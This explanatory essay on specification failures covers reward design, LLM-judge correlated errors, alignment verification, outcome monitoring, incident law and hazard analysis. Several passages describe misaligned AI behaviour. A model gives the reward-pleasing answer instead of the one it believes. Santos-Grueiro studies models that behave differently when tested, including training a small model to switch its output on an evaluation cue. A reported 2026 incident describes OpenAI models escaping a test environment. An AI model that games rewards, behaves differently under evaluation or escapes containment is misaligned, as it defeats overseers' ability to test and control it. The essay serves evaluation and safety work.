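In the paper's example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target and prefers that it travel over dirt rather than grass. One reward in the paper gives 1 point for the target, 0.1 for each square of dirt and −0.2 for each square of grass. Alice has not thought about lava, so suppose her reward gives it 0.

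On an invented map, the robot has two routes to the target. One crosses three squares of dirt and one of lava. The other crosses two squares of dirt and two of grass, and is worth 1 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.8.

| Possible true value of lava | Route across the lava | Route around it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| −1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

A robot that takes the stated reward literally will cross the lava, for 1.3 points instead of 0.8. But the training map had no lava, so Alice's reward would have worked equally well there under all three values. If they were equally likely before the robot saw her reward, they still are. The robot can learn about grass, though. If Alice had really preferred grass to dirt, her reward would have worked badly in training, so that preference becomes less likely.

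A robot that knows the value of lava is uncertain will still cross it if it maximizes average value, because the lava route is worth 1.0 on average and the route around it is worth 0.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which here goes around the lava. In simulations, robots that planned this way reliably avoided lava in the simplest settings, but did less well when they had to rely on a classifier trained only on the other types of terrain.

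This caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar square that contained a pot of gold. When uncertain, the robot may do better to ask Alice. A monitor could raise an alarm when the possible values of a route differ as widely as 0.3 and 1.4. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) ask the designer to compare possible rewards, and their method substantially outperformed the original in new environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) instead combines rewards that the designer wrote separately for several environments.

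But inverse reward design would not help the hiring company. The company had its own applicants in mind when it chose to predict who would stay, so the method would infer that staying probably goes with good work. In the world where good workers leave, that inference repeats the company's mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave systematic errors by designers to future work. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, some assumption about the designer is unavoidable, but the one this method makes is least reliable when the designer has misunderstood a familiar situation.

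### When the model is wrong about the intent

A language model may make the same mistake as its designers. Using cost to measure health needs was common in the industry, and a model trained on the industry's documents might treat it as sensible. A monitor would then find no conflict in the model's reasoning, even if the model had written down everything relevant.

A model may also disagree with a specification that is correct. Suppose a model's reasoning shows that it gave the answer it expected to earn the reward instead of the one it believed was right. Either the answer key or the model could be wrong. To find out which, someone has to check the answer independently of both, and few people can do that for the hardest problems.

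## What behavioural evaluations can catch

Developers usually check a model's answers with a behavioural evaluation. It consists of a set of tasks, a standard for good results, and a scorer that applies the standard. The scorer may be a program, a person or another model.

Suppose a system always does what its specification requires. For a task x, let s(x) be the result that the specification requires and r(x) the result that the evaluation's standard requires. An accurate scorer will then find a fault only on tasks where

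s(x) ≠ r(x)

A behavioural evaluation can catch these failures only if it judges behaviour by a standard that differs from the specification and includes tasks where the two disagree. Even with an excellent standard, it will find nothing if all its tasks come from situations the specification's writers had in mind. Random sampling from real use helps, but it can miss rare cases. If the standard and the specification differ in 1% of cases, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance.

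### Four designs

The hiring company might test its screener on past applicants whose records it held back from training, and score the predictions by who stayed for a year. This would show how accurately the screener predicts who stays. It could not show that staying is a poor measure of good work, however many applicants the company tested, because the test uses the same measure of success as the training did.

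If the company scored the same predictions against supervisors' ratings, those ratings could conflict with the leaving dates used as labels. The choice of test cases would still matter. At a branch where good workers happen to stay, the ratings and leaving dates would agree, so a screener that picks the wrong people everywhere else would pass a test on that branch alone.

Chatbot evaluations often give a judge model the rubric used in training, so they again test the system against its own specification. Others leave out the rubric and ask the judge which of two answers is better. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, leaving out the rubric reversed the panel's preference.

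Asking which answer is better gives the judge the most freedom to disagree with the specification. OpenAI's expert testers had the same freedom when they felt that GPT-4o was slightly off. The drawback is that the standard is unwritten and depends on what the judge takes "better" to mean. A judge trained on the same kind of human ratings as the reward may favour the same long or flattering answers.

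### Separate authors, shared mistakes

A second check adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Software engineers faced this problem with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same job and the system uses the majority result. This method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on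 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent, and eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

The students made their mistakes independently. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson published a reply accusing them of misdescribing it.

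*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents, using various models and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected. Voting still helped, as single programs failed an average of 387 times per million inputs and majority votes of three programs failed 131 times.

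The two teams used the same requirements document but explain the shared failures differently. Knight and Leveson had corrected the document after an earlier experiment and did not think it caused the failures. Ron and colleagues trace many of the failures to passages that are especially hard or ambiguous. Both could be largely right, since a passage can be hard to implement without being unclear.

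The experiments could detect only departures from the requirements. If the requirements had specified the wrong launch conditions, every program that implemented them correctly would have produced the same wrong decision as the reference program.

### What a second judge is worth

Language models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

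A judge that shares a model's mistake will mark it as correct. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 90 out of 100 questions, a model gets 80 right, and both are wrong on 8. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those eight, the judge will accept about five wrong answers. It will also reject two right answers that it doesn't know, so it will estimate the model's accuracy at about 83% instead of 80%. Kim and colleagues found this inflation whenever the judge was more accurate than the model, but judges underrated models that were more accurate than themselves.

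More recent judges are more accurate, but they often make errors on the same cases. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases with trusted labels. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56.

If two judges each have an error rate e, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

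e² + ρ e(1 − e)

If two judges each err in 8% of cases (e = 0.08), both are wrong in 0.64% of cases when their errors are independent and in 4.8% when their errors are correlated at ρ = 0.56. With that correlation, the second judge catches only about 40% of the first one's mistakes, instead of 92%.

For n judges with the same average correlation, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent judges:

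n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.56, two judges are worth 1.3 independent ones. Adding more judges raises this number towards a limit of 1/ρ, or about 1.8, so no number of such judges would be worth two independent ones.

| Panel | Average accuracy of each judge | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
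| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The table also shows that independent judges aren't necessarily accurate. The small models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the leading models' errors, but the small models were wrong a third of the time. Adding them to the six leading models doubled the panel's equivalent number of independent judges but raised its accuracy by only 1.5 points. Hossain and colleagues stress that the equivalent number of judges measures how much evidence the votes contain and does not predict how often the majority will be right.

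*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that unanimity among model judges is weaker evidence than it looks. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Having the models reason step by step made their errors more similar.

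Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as panels of models. That comparison favours people, because the correct answer to each question was defined as the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. People could therefore never be wrong as a group, and some of the answers counted as model errors may have been reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

A study of legal reasoning, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), also found that three judge models agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did. Yet the judge closest to the humans had a correlation of only 0.33 with their rankings. The judges ranked the study's three experimental settings in the same order as the humans did, so they may be adequate for coarse comparisons.

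These studies measured the errors that judges share with each other. For finding a specification failure, it matters more whether a judge shares the specification's errors. An average error rate of 8% is not reassuring if most of those errors occur where the specification is wrong. This could easily happen when one language model writes a rubric and a similar one judges the results. Hossain and colleagues sensibly recommend checking for shared mistakes with a small set of trusted examples, but whoever labels those examples has to understand the intent behind the specification.

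### When a test can prove alignment

In some circumstances, a short test can prove that a system has the right values. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) compares such a test to a driving test. It calls a robot aligned if its behaviour is the best possible according to a human's reward function.

They assume that the reward for a situation is a weighted sum of its features, with weights w for the human and w′ for the robot. In each situation, the tester works out which actions are best under w. For a best action a and a worse action b, let Φ(a) and Φ(b) be the total features that the tester expects to follow from each, with later ones counting for less. The robot passes if

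w′ · (Φ(a) − Φ(b)) > 0

for every such pair. This means that the robot also prefers the human's best action to every worse one. If it passes, any plan that is best by its own reward is also best by the human's.

Many of these conditions are redundant. In one example, a robot on an island gains 50 points for reaching its goal and loses 1 for each square of land and 50 for each square of water. Two questions are enough to verify any robot on that map: would it rather reach the goal than cross more land, and would it rather cross land than water?

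A more general theorem shows that two tests are enough to verify approximate alignment across infinitely many environments that share the same states and human reward. The tester must be able to design the test environments and see everything the robot would do in them.

Both results assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it always takes an action that is best by its own reward. Without that assumption, a tester who can only watch what the robot does cannot prove exact alignment with any finite number of observations. For example, a robot that tosses a coin on each question to choose between a right and a wrong action will pass a ten-question test about once in a thousand attempts.

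The theorems also assume that the human's reward function is correct. If the hiring company entered "stays for a year" as its reward, a screener could pass a perfect test and be proven aligned with the wrong goal. Similarly, if the company has no feature for the quality of people's work, it cannot write a test question about it.

Brown and colleagues also tried to build tests from people's preferences, for cases where nobody can write the reward down. In a driving simulation, the best tests were 100% accurate when a program with a known reward stood in for the person. In a pilot study, a test built from real people's preferences was 72% accurate.

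### Models that behave differently when tested

Evaluations have another limit that is easy to confuse with a faulty standard. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers models whose behaviour depends on whether they are in a test. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees the model's behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
- The model's behaviour can depend on a signal that indicates a test, such as the format of the prompt.
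- There are two possible sets of values that would produce identical behaviour in those interactions but different behaviour elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, the test results have the same distribution whichever of the two sets of values the model has. As with the hiring company's two worlds, analysing the results therefore can't determine which set it is.

The proof is short because the third assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion. The theorem therefore matters for a particular model only if there is reason to think such a pair of values is possible for that model. Santos-Grueiro argues that this is likely for large language models because they are flexible enough to fit any finite set of tests in many ways.

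A second result is more useful for designing tests. Let I be the mutual information between what the model observes and whether it is in a test, which measures how much the observations reveal about that. If tests and real use are equally likely, the total variation distance V between the model's behaviour in the two settings satisfies

V ≤ √(2I)

If I is 0.02, V can be at most 0.2. If the model's observations reveal nothing about whether it is being tested, it must behave the same way on average in tests and in real use. Evaluators can therefore limit the difference by making tests look more like real use.

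Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with a simulated agent that crosses a bridge over lava. The bridge always had guardrails in tests but only half the time in use. One version of the agent was always careful, and the other took a risky shortcut when the guardrails were missing. In tests, the careful version failed 0.009% of the time and the other failed 0.008% of the time. In use, the careful version failed 0.024% of the time and the other failed 48.4% of the time.

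The paper also includes a small demonstration with a real language model, Llama-3.2-3B. Santos-Grueiro trained it to answer every request with "REFUSE" when the system prompt announced an evaluation, and with "COMPLY" when the prompt announced normal use. On new requests with the same two system prompts, the model gave the intended label every time. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the system prompts but kept their meaning, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, and in two-thirds of the cases it gave neither label.

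This shows that ordinary training can put such a switch into a small model, but not that models acquire switches without anyone training them to. This model had learned to recognise particular wording more than the idea of a test, so an evaluator who varied the wording would soon have noticed something odd.

Santos-Grueiro's problem is uncertainty about what a model will do outside the test, even if the evaluator knows exactly what good behaviour is. In a specification failure, the model may behave the same way everywhere, but the evaluator can't be sure the standard is right. The remedies therefore differ. Santos-Grueiro recommends examining a model's internal workings, which might reveal a hidden switch in its behaviour. The health algorithm that predicted cost had no such switch, and more realistic tests would not have helped while patients' bills were the standard.

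## Measuring outcomes and collecting reports of harm

A hospital that chooses patients for a care programme by predicted cost can judge the results by something other than cost. It could pick patients at random from inside and outside the programme and have a nurse assess whether each one gets the care they need. The nurse's findings could expose a specification failure, as the supervisors' ratings could at the hiring company, and this is the best reply to the claim that monitoring can never do so. Most of the difficulties are practical, but deciding which outcome to measure is not.

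### How many patients to assess

Suppose that, at the same score, 30% of White patients and 40% of Black patients have unmet needs. The hospital assesses n patients from each group and tests whether the two rates differ. By convention, it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (the test's power). If p₁ and p₂ are the true rates, it needs roughly

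n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square brackets contain the random variation in the two groups. With rates of 0.3 and 0.4, n is 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 350 patients per group.

| True rates in the two groups | Patients to assess in each group |
|---|---|
| 30% and 50% | 90 |
| 30% and 40% | 350 |
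| 30% and 35% | 1,370 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of observations needed. The hiring company needed only twenty ratings because the two possibilities it was comparing were so different. Rare harms take many observations to detect, even when one group suffers them twice as often as another.

If each assessment takes an hour, 700 of them would take one nurse about 20 weeks. That seems a modest amount of work for a hospital that scores almost 50,000 patients.

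The hospital's sampling method also matters. Only about 12% of the patients studied by Obermeyer and colleagues were Black, so a simple random sample would need about 1,720 patients to give the same statistical power. Sampling equal numbers from each racial group cuts this to about 700, but the hospital must already suspect that race matters. If the algorithm instead fails people who live far from a clinic, a sample balanced by race may include too few of them to reveal the failure.

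A single round with 80% power misses a real difference one time in five. Four rounds with fresh patients would almost certainly find it at least once. But if there were no difference, four rounds would have a 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so the hospital would need a stricter threshold for each round.

### Late and missing outcomes

Some outcomes are known too late to be much use. To find out how long liver recipients live beyond the fifth year, the transplant service has to wait more than five years, and by then it may have changed the score. It can check survival at one year instead, but that may miss the years in dispute.

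Missing outcomes are harder to deal with than late ones, because a larger sample doesn't help. Suppose the hospital invites 1,000 patients from each group. In the first group, 30% have unmet needs, and 80% of patients attend the assessment, regardless of need. In the second group, 40% have unmet needs, but only half of those patients attend, perhaps because the problems that keep them from seeing a doctor also keep them from seeing the nurse. Of the other 600 patients, 80% attend. The nurse finds unmet needs in 200 of the 680 patients who attend, or 29%, compared with 30% in the first group, so the assessments don't show that the second group has greater unmet needs.

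An accurate report would account for the patients who did not come. In the second group, the true rate of unmet needs could be from 20%, if none of the 320 absent patients had them, to 52%, if all of them did. Visiting some of the absent patients at home would narrow that range far more than inviting another thousand patients.

Even if the hospital measures a difference accurately, the algorithm may not have caused it. Black patients may have had more unmet needs before the hospital bought the software. To separate the two explanations, the hospital needs a comparison, such as similar patients whom doctors chose without the score, or a few places that it fills at random.

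The nurse also needs a form. One that asks only about diagnosed conditions will miss people who have never had a diagnosis, and one that asks whether patients are satisfied with their care will miss people who have learned to expect little. Whoever writes the form can make the same kind of mistake as whoever chose cost as the label.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Social media companies mostly rank posts by how likely a user is to engage with them, for example by replying, sharing or lingering. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a feed that put the newest posts first, so by that standard the ranking worked. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked users whether they wanted the posts that the ranking showed them.

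In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten posts that the ranking would have shown each person, and covered the page while collecting them. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts that person followed as a baseline, since people who follow angry accounts will see angry posts under any ranking. Participants then read all the posts in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

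The table gives the effect of the engagement ranking compared with the newest-first feed, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Effect |
|---|---|
| User wants to see such posts (all posts) | +0.06 |
| User wants to see such posts (political posts) | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author (all posts) | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author (political posts) | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
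| Reader's view of their own political opponents | −0.17 |

If Twitter had monitored only the average of what users said they wanted, it would have seen a slight improvement. The ranking conflicted with users' stated preferences only in political posts, so someone had to check those posts separately to find the problem. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to leave readers happier and less angry, because they thought a pleasant feed would keep people coming back. Readers did feel a little happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

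It is less clear what Twitter should have done about it. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about twenty posts for each person by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it had fewer posts from the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A company that optimized for users' stated wishes might therefore give them a more comfortable feed that also confirmed what they already believed. In a variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, hostility fell sharply without this side effect.

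The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users generally, and rating posts in a survey is not much like scrolling through them. The study also measured how participants felt right after reading each post. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found no significant effect of ranking on political polarisation over up to three months. So the evidence that users didn't want these political posts is stronger than the evidence that the posts did lasting harm.

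Whether this was a specification failure depends on whose intent counts. If Twitter's owners wanted people to spend more time on the site, the ranking worked as intended, but if they wanted to show people what those people value, it partly failed.

A later study of the same site, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggests how a ranking can get this wrong. It found that the algorithm amplified posts that conflicted with many users' values, particularly those of Democrats. Democrats often replied to such posts to argue, and the algorithm may have counted these objections as interest and learned to show Democrats more of the same posts. The researchers have not yet tested this explanation with an experiment.

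### Complaints, appeals and incident reports

People can complain about a system without knowing its specification. They compare what happened to them with what they needed or expected, so a complaint can reveal a fault that nobody thought to measure. User feedback was among the signals OpenAI was watching in the days before it withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o.

The number of complaints is a poor guide to the amount of harm, however. Roughly,

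complaints = people harmed × share who notice × share of those who complain

Suppose a hospital's booking system loses 1,000 appointments. Everyone affected notices and 5% complain, so the hospital receives 50 complaints. An algorithm also wrongly leaves 10,000 people out of a care programme. If 1% of them find out and 5% of those complain, the hospital receives five complaints. A manager who dealt with the most common complaints first would start with the booking system, although the algorithm harmed ten times as many people.

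People left out of a programme may not complain because they don't know that it exists or that software scored them for it. Even a patient who knew their own score could not have found the fault in the health algorithm, because it was visible only when comparing groups. People who like what harms them won't complain either, and a user may well give a flattering response a thumbs-up.

Appeals are also biased because people appeal only against decisions that go against them. Applicants rejected by the hiring company's screener might appeal, but nobody who got a job by mistake will. The result also depends on what the reviewer checks. If the reviewer checks only that the software calculated the score correctly, every appeal will fail and the company will have a reassuring record. If the reviewer asks whether the applicant would do the job well, an appeal can expose the poor label.

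A few complaints can suggest which outcome to measure, and a random sample can then show how common the harm is, including among people who never complained. In the workshops and papers that Rao and colleagues reviewed, practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance on both field studies and incident monitoring. The survey also lists the lack of shared information about incidents as a barrier to monitoring.

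### What companies must report by law

Lawmakers can base a legal duty to report harm on how a product behaved or on what happened to people, and US rules on medical devices do both. The US Food and Drug Administration's regulation *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) defines a malfunction as a device's failure to "meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended". The regulation ties "intended" to the use for which the company labels or markets the device, so whether the second half of the definition covers a device that meets a flawed specification depends on how the company describes it. Software that finds the most expensive patients would arguably be malfunctioning if it were sold as a tool for finding the sickest ones, but not if it were sold as a cost predictor.

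Manufacturers must report a device malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. They must also report when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, whether or not it malfunctioned. The regulation includes harm from "improper or inadequate design".

An insulin pump can follow its dosing rule perfectly and still give some patients too much insulin because the rule is wrong. If a patient nearly dies, the manufacturer has to report it. If a relative notices in time and gives the patient sugar, there may be no serious injury, and the manufacturer may decide there was no malfunction because the pump followed its rule. The near miss could then go unreported, though a similar one caused by a broken valve would have to be reported.

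The European Union's AI Act also looks at consequences, but it requires something more. A serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
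- serious harm to property or the environment

The AI Act doesn't define "incident". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes an incident as a "not planned/programmed deviation in the characteristics of performance", and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as the technical documentation states. Read literally, this wording would exclude many specification failures, because a system that follows a flawed plan has not deviated from it.

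The draft's examples suggest otherwise. They include a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender, and a credit score that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. Either system might be doing exactly what its developers trained it to do. The draft also says the distinction between incidents and malfunctions should not be strict. The examples are probably a better guide to what the Commission wants, but a company that preferred not to report could cite the definition.

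The draft interprets the fundamental-rights category as covering only significant interference on a large scale, so companies would not have to report the rejection of a single applicant. Detecting large-scale interference requires comparing groups, and a single complaint does not contain enough information for that. Providers have 15 days to report a serious incident after they become aware of it, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for widespread infringements or disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that measures only how well its software predicts cost may never become aware of this kind of harm, so its deadline may never start.

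These duties will have little practical effect for some time. The reporting article has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date according to the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment the European Union adopted in July 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Systems on the market before those dates come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. So it seems that hardly any provider of a high-risk system will have to report before December 2027, and a private company's hiring screener sold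 before then may never be covered. The Commission also has until September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should plan their monitoring, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. A ranking or label that slightly disadvantages many people is much harder to recognise as an incident because, unlike the escape, it has no date or identifiable victim.

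### Defects in manufacture and design

Product liability law, which decides when a company must pay for harm, has long separated malfunctions from faulty specifications. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of US law, divides product defects into manufacturing defects, design defects, and inadequate instructions or warnings. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took every possible care. A court can therefore check for one by comparing the product with its design drawings or with another unit from the same factory.

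That comparison is useless for a design defect, because every unit has the same fault. Courts therefore need a standard from outside the design, and US states disagree about which to use. The older test asks whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The newer test weighs the design's risks against its benefits, usually by asking whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. About half the states have abandoned or restricted the older test in favour of the newer one, according to *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024).

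Looking for an alternative design can be a practical way to find specification failures in learned systems. For the health algorithm, the alternative was to keep the same inputs and training method but use a different label. The consumer expectations test would be less helpful there, since few patients know what such software should do. An injury does not by itself prove a defect under either test, and products working exactly as they should can injure people, according to a casebook on Open Casebook. A patient left out of a care programme would also have to prove that the programme would have prevented a particular injury.

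The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) explicitly covers software. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a starting point fixed by the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, published in May 2026. The directive uses a single test for all defects, which is whether the product provides the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, it treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

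Since the test doesn't mention the maker's design, a system can behave exactly as specified and still be defective, but such a defect is harder to prove. The directive requires courts to presume a defect when an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use, which helps the owner of a robot mower that suddenly drives into the street. Someone harmed by a system that behaved as its developers specified cannot rely on that presumption. They may have to show that the system broke a mandatory safety rule, or persuade the court to order the company to disclose how it chose the objective.

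## Reviewing the objective before and after release

A company can review its choice of objective before release. If a court ordered the company to explain that choice, the review would come after someone had suffered harm. In an objective review, people examine whether the specification expresses the intent behind it. Testers accept a standard, such as staying for a year, and measure how closely the system meets it. Reviewers question the standard itself by asking what could still go wrong if the system met it perfectly.

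A reviewer who looked only at the hiring company's logs would be no better off than a monitor, because the logs would look the same in both cases. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes a similar point about medical labels. If a diagnosis is more common in one group's records than in another's, no one can tell from the records alone whether the groups differ in health or doctors diagnose them differently. Finding out almost always takes experts in the field, and sometimes a purpose-built study. In the hiring case, someone who has managed a shop may know that good staff get better offers and leave. Reviewers bring this kind of knowledge and can ask for data that nobody has been collecting.

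### Writing down two targets

Two of the researchers who found the racial gap in the health algorithm, Obermeyer and Mullainathan, later helped to write the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), a guide for organisations that use such software. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *UChicago releases playbook to eliminate AI bias in healthcare* and the American Hospital Association's *4 Steps to Mitigate Algorithmic Bias* (2021), it has four steps:

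1. List every algorithm that the organisation uses or is developing. A senior manager keeps the list and consults a committee of people from inside and outside the organisation.
2. For each algorithm, write down the ideal target (what it should predict) and the actual target (what it does predict). Compare the two for each group of people, and find out why they differ.
3. Retrain the algorithm on a better target, or stop using it.
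4. Make someone responsible for keeping the same mistake out of future algorithms, and repeat the checks regularly.

For the hiring screener, the two targets would be "does the job well" and "stays for a year". For the health algorithm, they would be "needs care" and "costs money". Writing down each pair takes minutes and is enough to show that the targets differ. Finding out how much the difference matters requires data, such as the records of illness that exposed the racial gap.

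The playbook's comparison between groups can miss a target that is equally wrong for everyone, because the playbook is about bias. Suppose that, in the world where good workers leave, the company compares the men it hired with the women it hired. In both groups 50% do the job well, so the company finds no gap, although 65% of all applicants would have done it well. Reviewers should therefore also compare the people a system selects with the people it rejects.

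According to Chicago Booth's *Holding algorithmic bias at bay*, the playbook's writers have applied its lessons in financial technology and criminal justice as well as health care.

An audit of a finished product comes late. *Foundations for fairness in digital health apps* points out that the problem may come from an early choice by developers, perhaps one they made without noticing. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that a dataset's documentation state who chose the labels and how the labels were produced, and flag risky proxies. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a design-stage question that a team can answer before training anything: is the prediction target an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs?

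### Starting from the harm

The target audit starts from what an organisation wants, while Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from unacceptable losses, such as deaths in an explosion, and works back to the actions that could cause them.

Leveson's *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements* uses the example of a chemical reactor that must never contain catalyst unless cooling water is flowing. The analyst takes each action the control software can perform and looks for four kinds of danger: the software doesn't act when it should, acts when it shouldn't, acts too early or too late, or stops too soon or carries on too long. None of these requires a broken part. Software that opens the catalyst valve a minute before the water valve may be meeting its requirements exactly.

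The control software of the Boeing 737 MAX is an example of this. Two of these aircraft crashed, on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes* (Appicharla, 2023) quotes an analysis by Daniels and Tudor, who say the software implemented its requirements correctly. But those requirements made it apply full nose-down trim (an adjustment of the tail that pushes the nose down) when the sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air failed.

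In the table, the entries for the reactor are Leveson's. Those for the aircraft are an illustration.

| When the action is dangerous | Reactor: open the catalyst valve | 737 MAX: trim the nose down |
|---|---|---|
| The software doesn't do it | (none) | The aircraft is close to a stall |
| The software does it | The water valve is not open | The nose is not too high |
| Wrong time or order | Too long before the water valve opens | Straight after the pilots have trimmed the nose up |
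| Stops too soon or goes on too long | (none) | The tail reaches the limit of its movement |

The analyst then asks how each dangerous action could come about. Leveson explains that a controller acts on a model of the process it controls, and that accidents often happen when this model is wrong. The MAX software based its model of the wing's angle on a sensor, so a false reading was enough to make it trim the nose down in level flight. An analyst might therefore write a constraint such as "never trim the nose down on the reading of one sensor alone". This constraint conflicts with the requirements that Daniels and Tudor describe, so engineers could use it as an independent reference in tests and monitors. A monitor that compared the software only with its requirements would not have raised an alarm on either flight.

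Daniels and Tudor conclude that engineers should focus on writing better requirements in formal languages and using tools to check that they are complete and consistent. Such tools can find contradictions and vague terms, but the requirement "if the sensor reads too high, trim the nose down" contains neither. A tool could reject it only if someone had already written down that sensors fail and that diving from level flight is unacceptable. Engineers identify such hazards through a hazard analysis.

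Appicharla objects instead that this account leaves out people and organisations. Poor decisions by senior managers can lie dormant for years until a local fault triggers them. That seems right, so reviewers should also ask who accepted a requirement and what they knew at the time. Appicharla also cites the psychologist James Reason's warning that hindsight makes it easy for investigators to judge designers blind or reckless. The aircraft's column in the table would certainly have been harder to fill in before the two crashes.

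The same steps work for software that makes recommendations. For the care programme, the unacceptable loss is that a seriously ill patient gets no help, and the action is offering a place. An analyst would write "the patient is very ill but has low bills" under "the software doesn't do it", and would then have to find out whether such patients exist. STPA is harder to apply to a news feed that makes millions of people slightly angrier, because no single action is clearly unsafe.

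### Whether a measure deserves its name

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the thing it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as personality, which nobody can observe directly, and Jacobs and Wallach brought it into research on algorithmic fairness in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). Suppose the hiring company starts calling its predictions of who will stay "quality scores". A reviewer could test the name in several ways:

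- Face validity: do people who know the job regard staying as a sign of good work?
- Content validity: does staying reflect all the important parts of the job, including getting on with customers?
- Convergent validity: does it correlate with other measures of good work, such as supervisors' ratings?
- Discriminant validity: is it unrelated to things that have nothing to do with good work, such as living near the office?

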